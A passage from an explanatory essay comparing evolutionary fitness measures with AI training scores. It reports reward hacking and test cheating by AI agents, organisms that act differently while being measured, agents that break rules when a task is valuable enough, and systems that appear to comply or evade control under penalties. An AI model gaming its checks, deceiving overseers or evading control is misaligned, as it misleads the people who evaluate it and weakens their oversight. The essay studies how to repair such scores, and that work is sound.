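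Selection can also favour helping people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a family of AI systems that gives up some of its own reproduction when it helps people, who restore systems after a shared failure. Helping can spread if people mainly restore the systems that helped them. How accurately people identify those systems plays much the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule. If people restore every system equally, families that don't help do better, even when help benefits people.

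### What a designer can do that evolution can't

Unlike evolution, a designer has an intention apart from the formula, can watch what happens, and can change the score. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researcher Peter Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that jumped. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how high a creature lifted the block that had started closest to the ground. Scores rose almost tenfold, but when Krcah watched the creatures, some were long poles that kicked up their feet and fell over head first.

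Krcah could call this a failure because he had wanted jumping. If natural selection had produced the same poles because falling over helped them reproduce, there would have been no intended behaviour to compare them with.

AI developers can make the same kind of correction. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, OpenAI is changing its training to teach agents to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

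These advantages help only if the designer checks the right evidence. Krcah's figures looked like a success until he watched the creatures, and Ofria's organisms at first passed his test by not copying while he measured them. Designers can therefore use the history of fitness to find gaps in a score, but we can't use it to predict how often AI developers will miss them.

### How well do the usual repairs work?

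Counting later results improved the measurement of fitness more than most other repairs did. In the Swiss parish records, the number of grandchildren predicted long-run genetic contribution much better than the number of children. A similar repair for code would be to check whether a program still works after months of use. Waiting for later results has the same drawbacks for code as it did for fitness. Vaid recommends a quicker version, in which a system accepts code only after the code passes hidden tests.

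Rewarding net results is an easier repair. Subtracting a point for each death cancelled the reward for wasted births, but only when later rewards were not discounted. A coding agent that gained a point for each new feature and lost one for each later fault would likewise have an incentive to rush if faults took a long time to appear. It would lose nothing for faults found after training ended.

Combining several measures often just moves the problem to the choice of weights. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent with fixed weights will break any rule if the task is valuable enough. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability 1/(1 + e^(3 − 0.5V)), where V is the value of the task. It breaks the rule 12 per cent of the time when V is 2, but 88 per cent when V is 10. A strict ban would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from learning that a rule was mistaken.

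A second measure can be more useful when it is kept out of the score. Creatures in PolyWorld gained nothing by changing Yaeger's plot of energy flows, so selection did not distort it.

In the artificial worlds, human review helped the most in practice. Yaeger changed the energy rules after seeing the cannibals, and Ofria found a working test after two failed attempts. But review can create its own incentives. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties must be strong enough to discourage systems from serving only themselves, but if they are too strong, systems do better by appearing to comply or evading control than by complying. Good behaviour that depends on control may also fade once the control ends.

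Catching a cheat may not be enough either. Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat they were warned about had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was already labelled "accepted".
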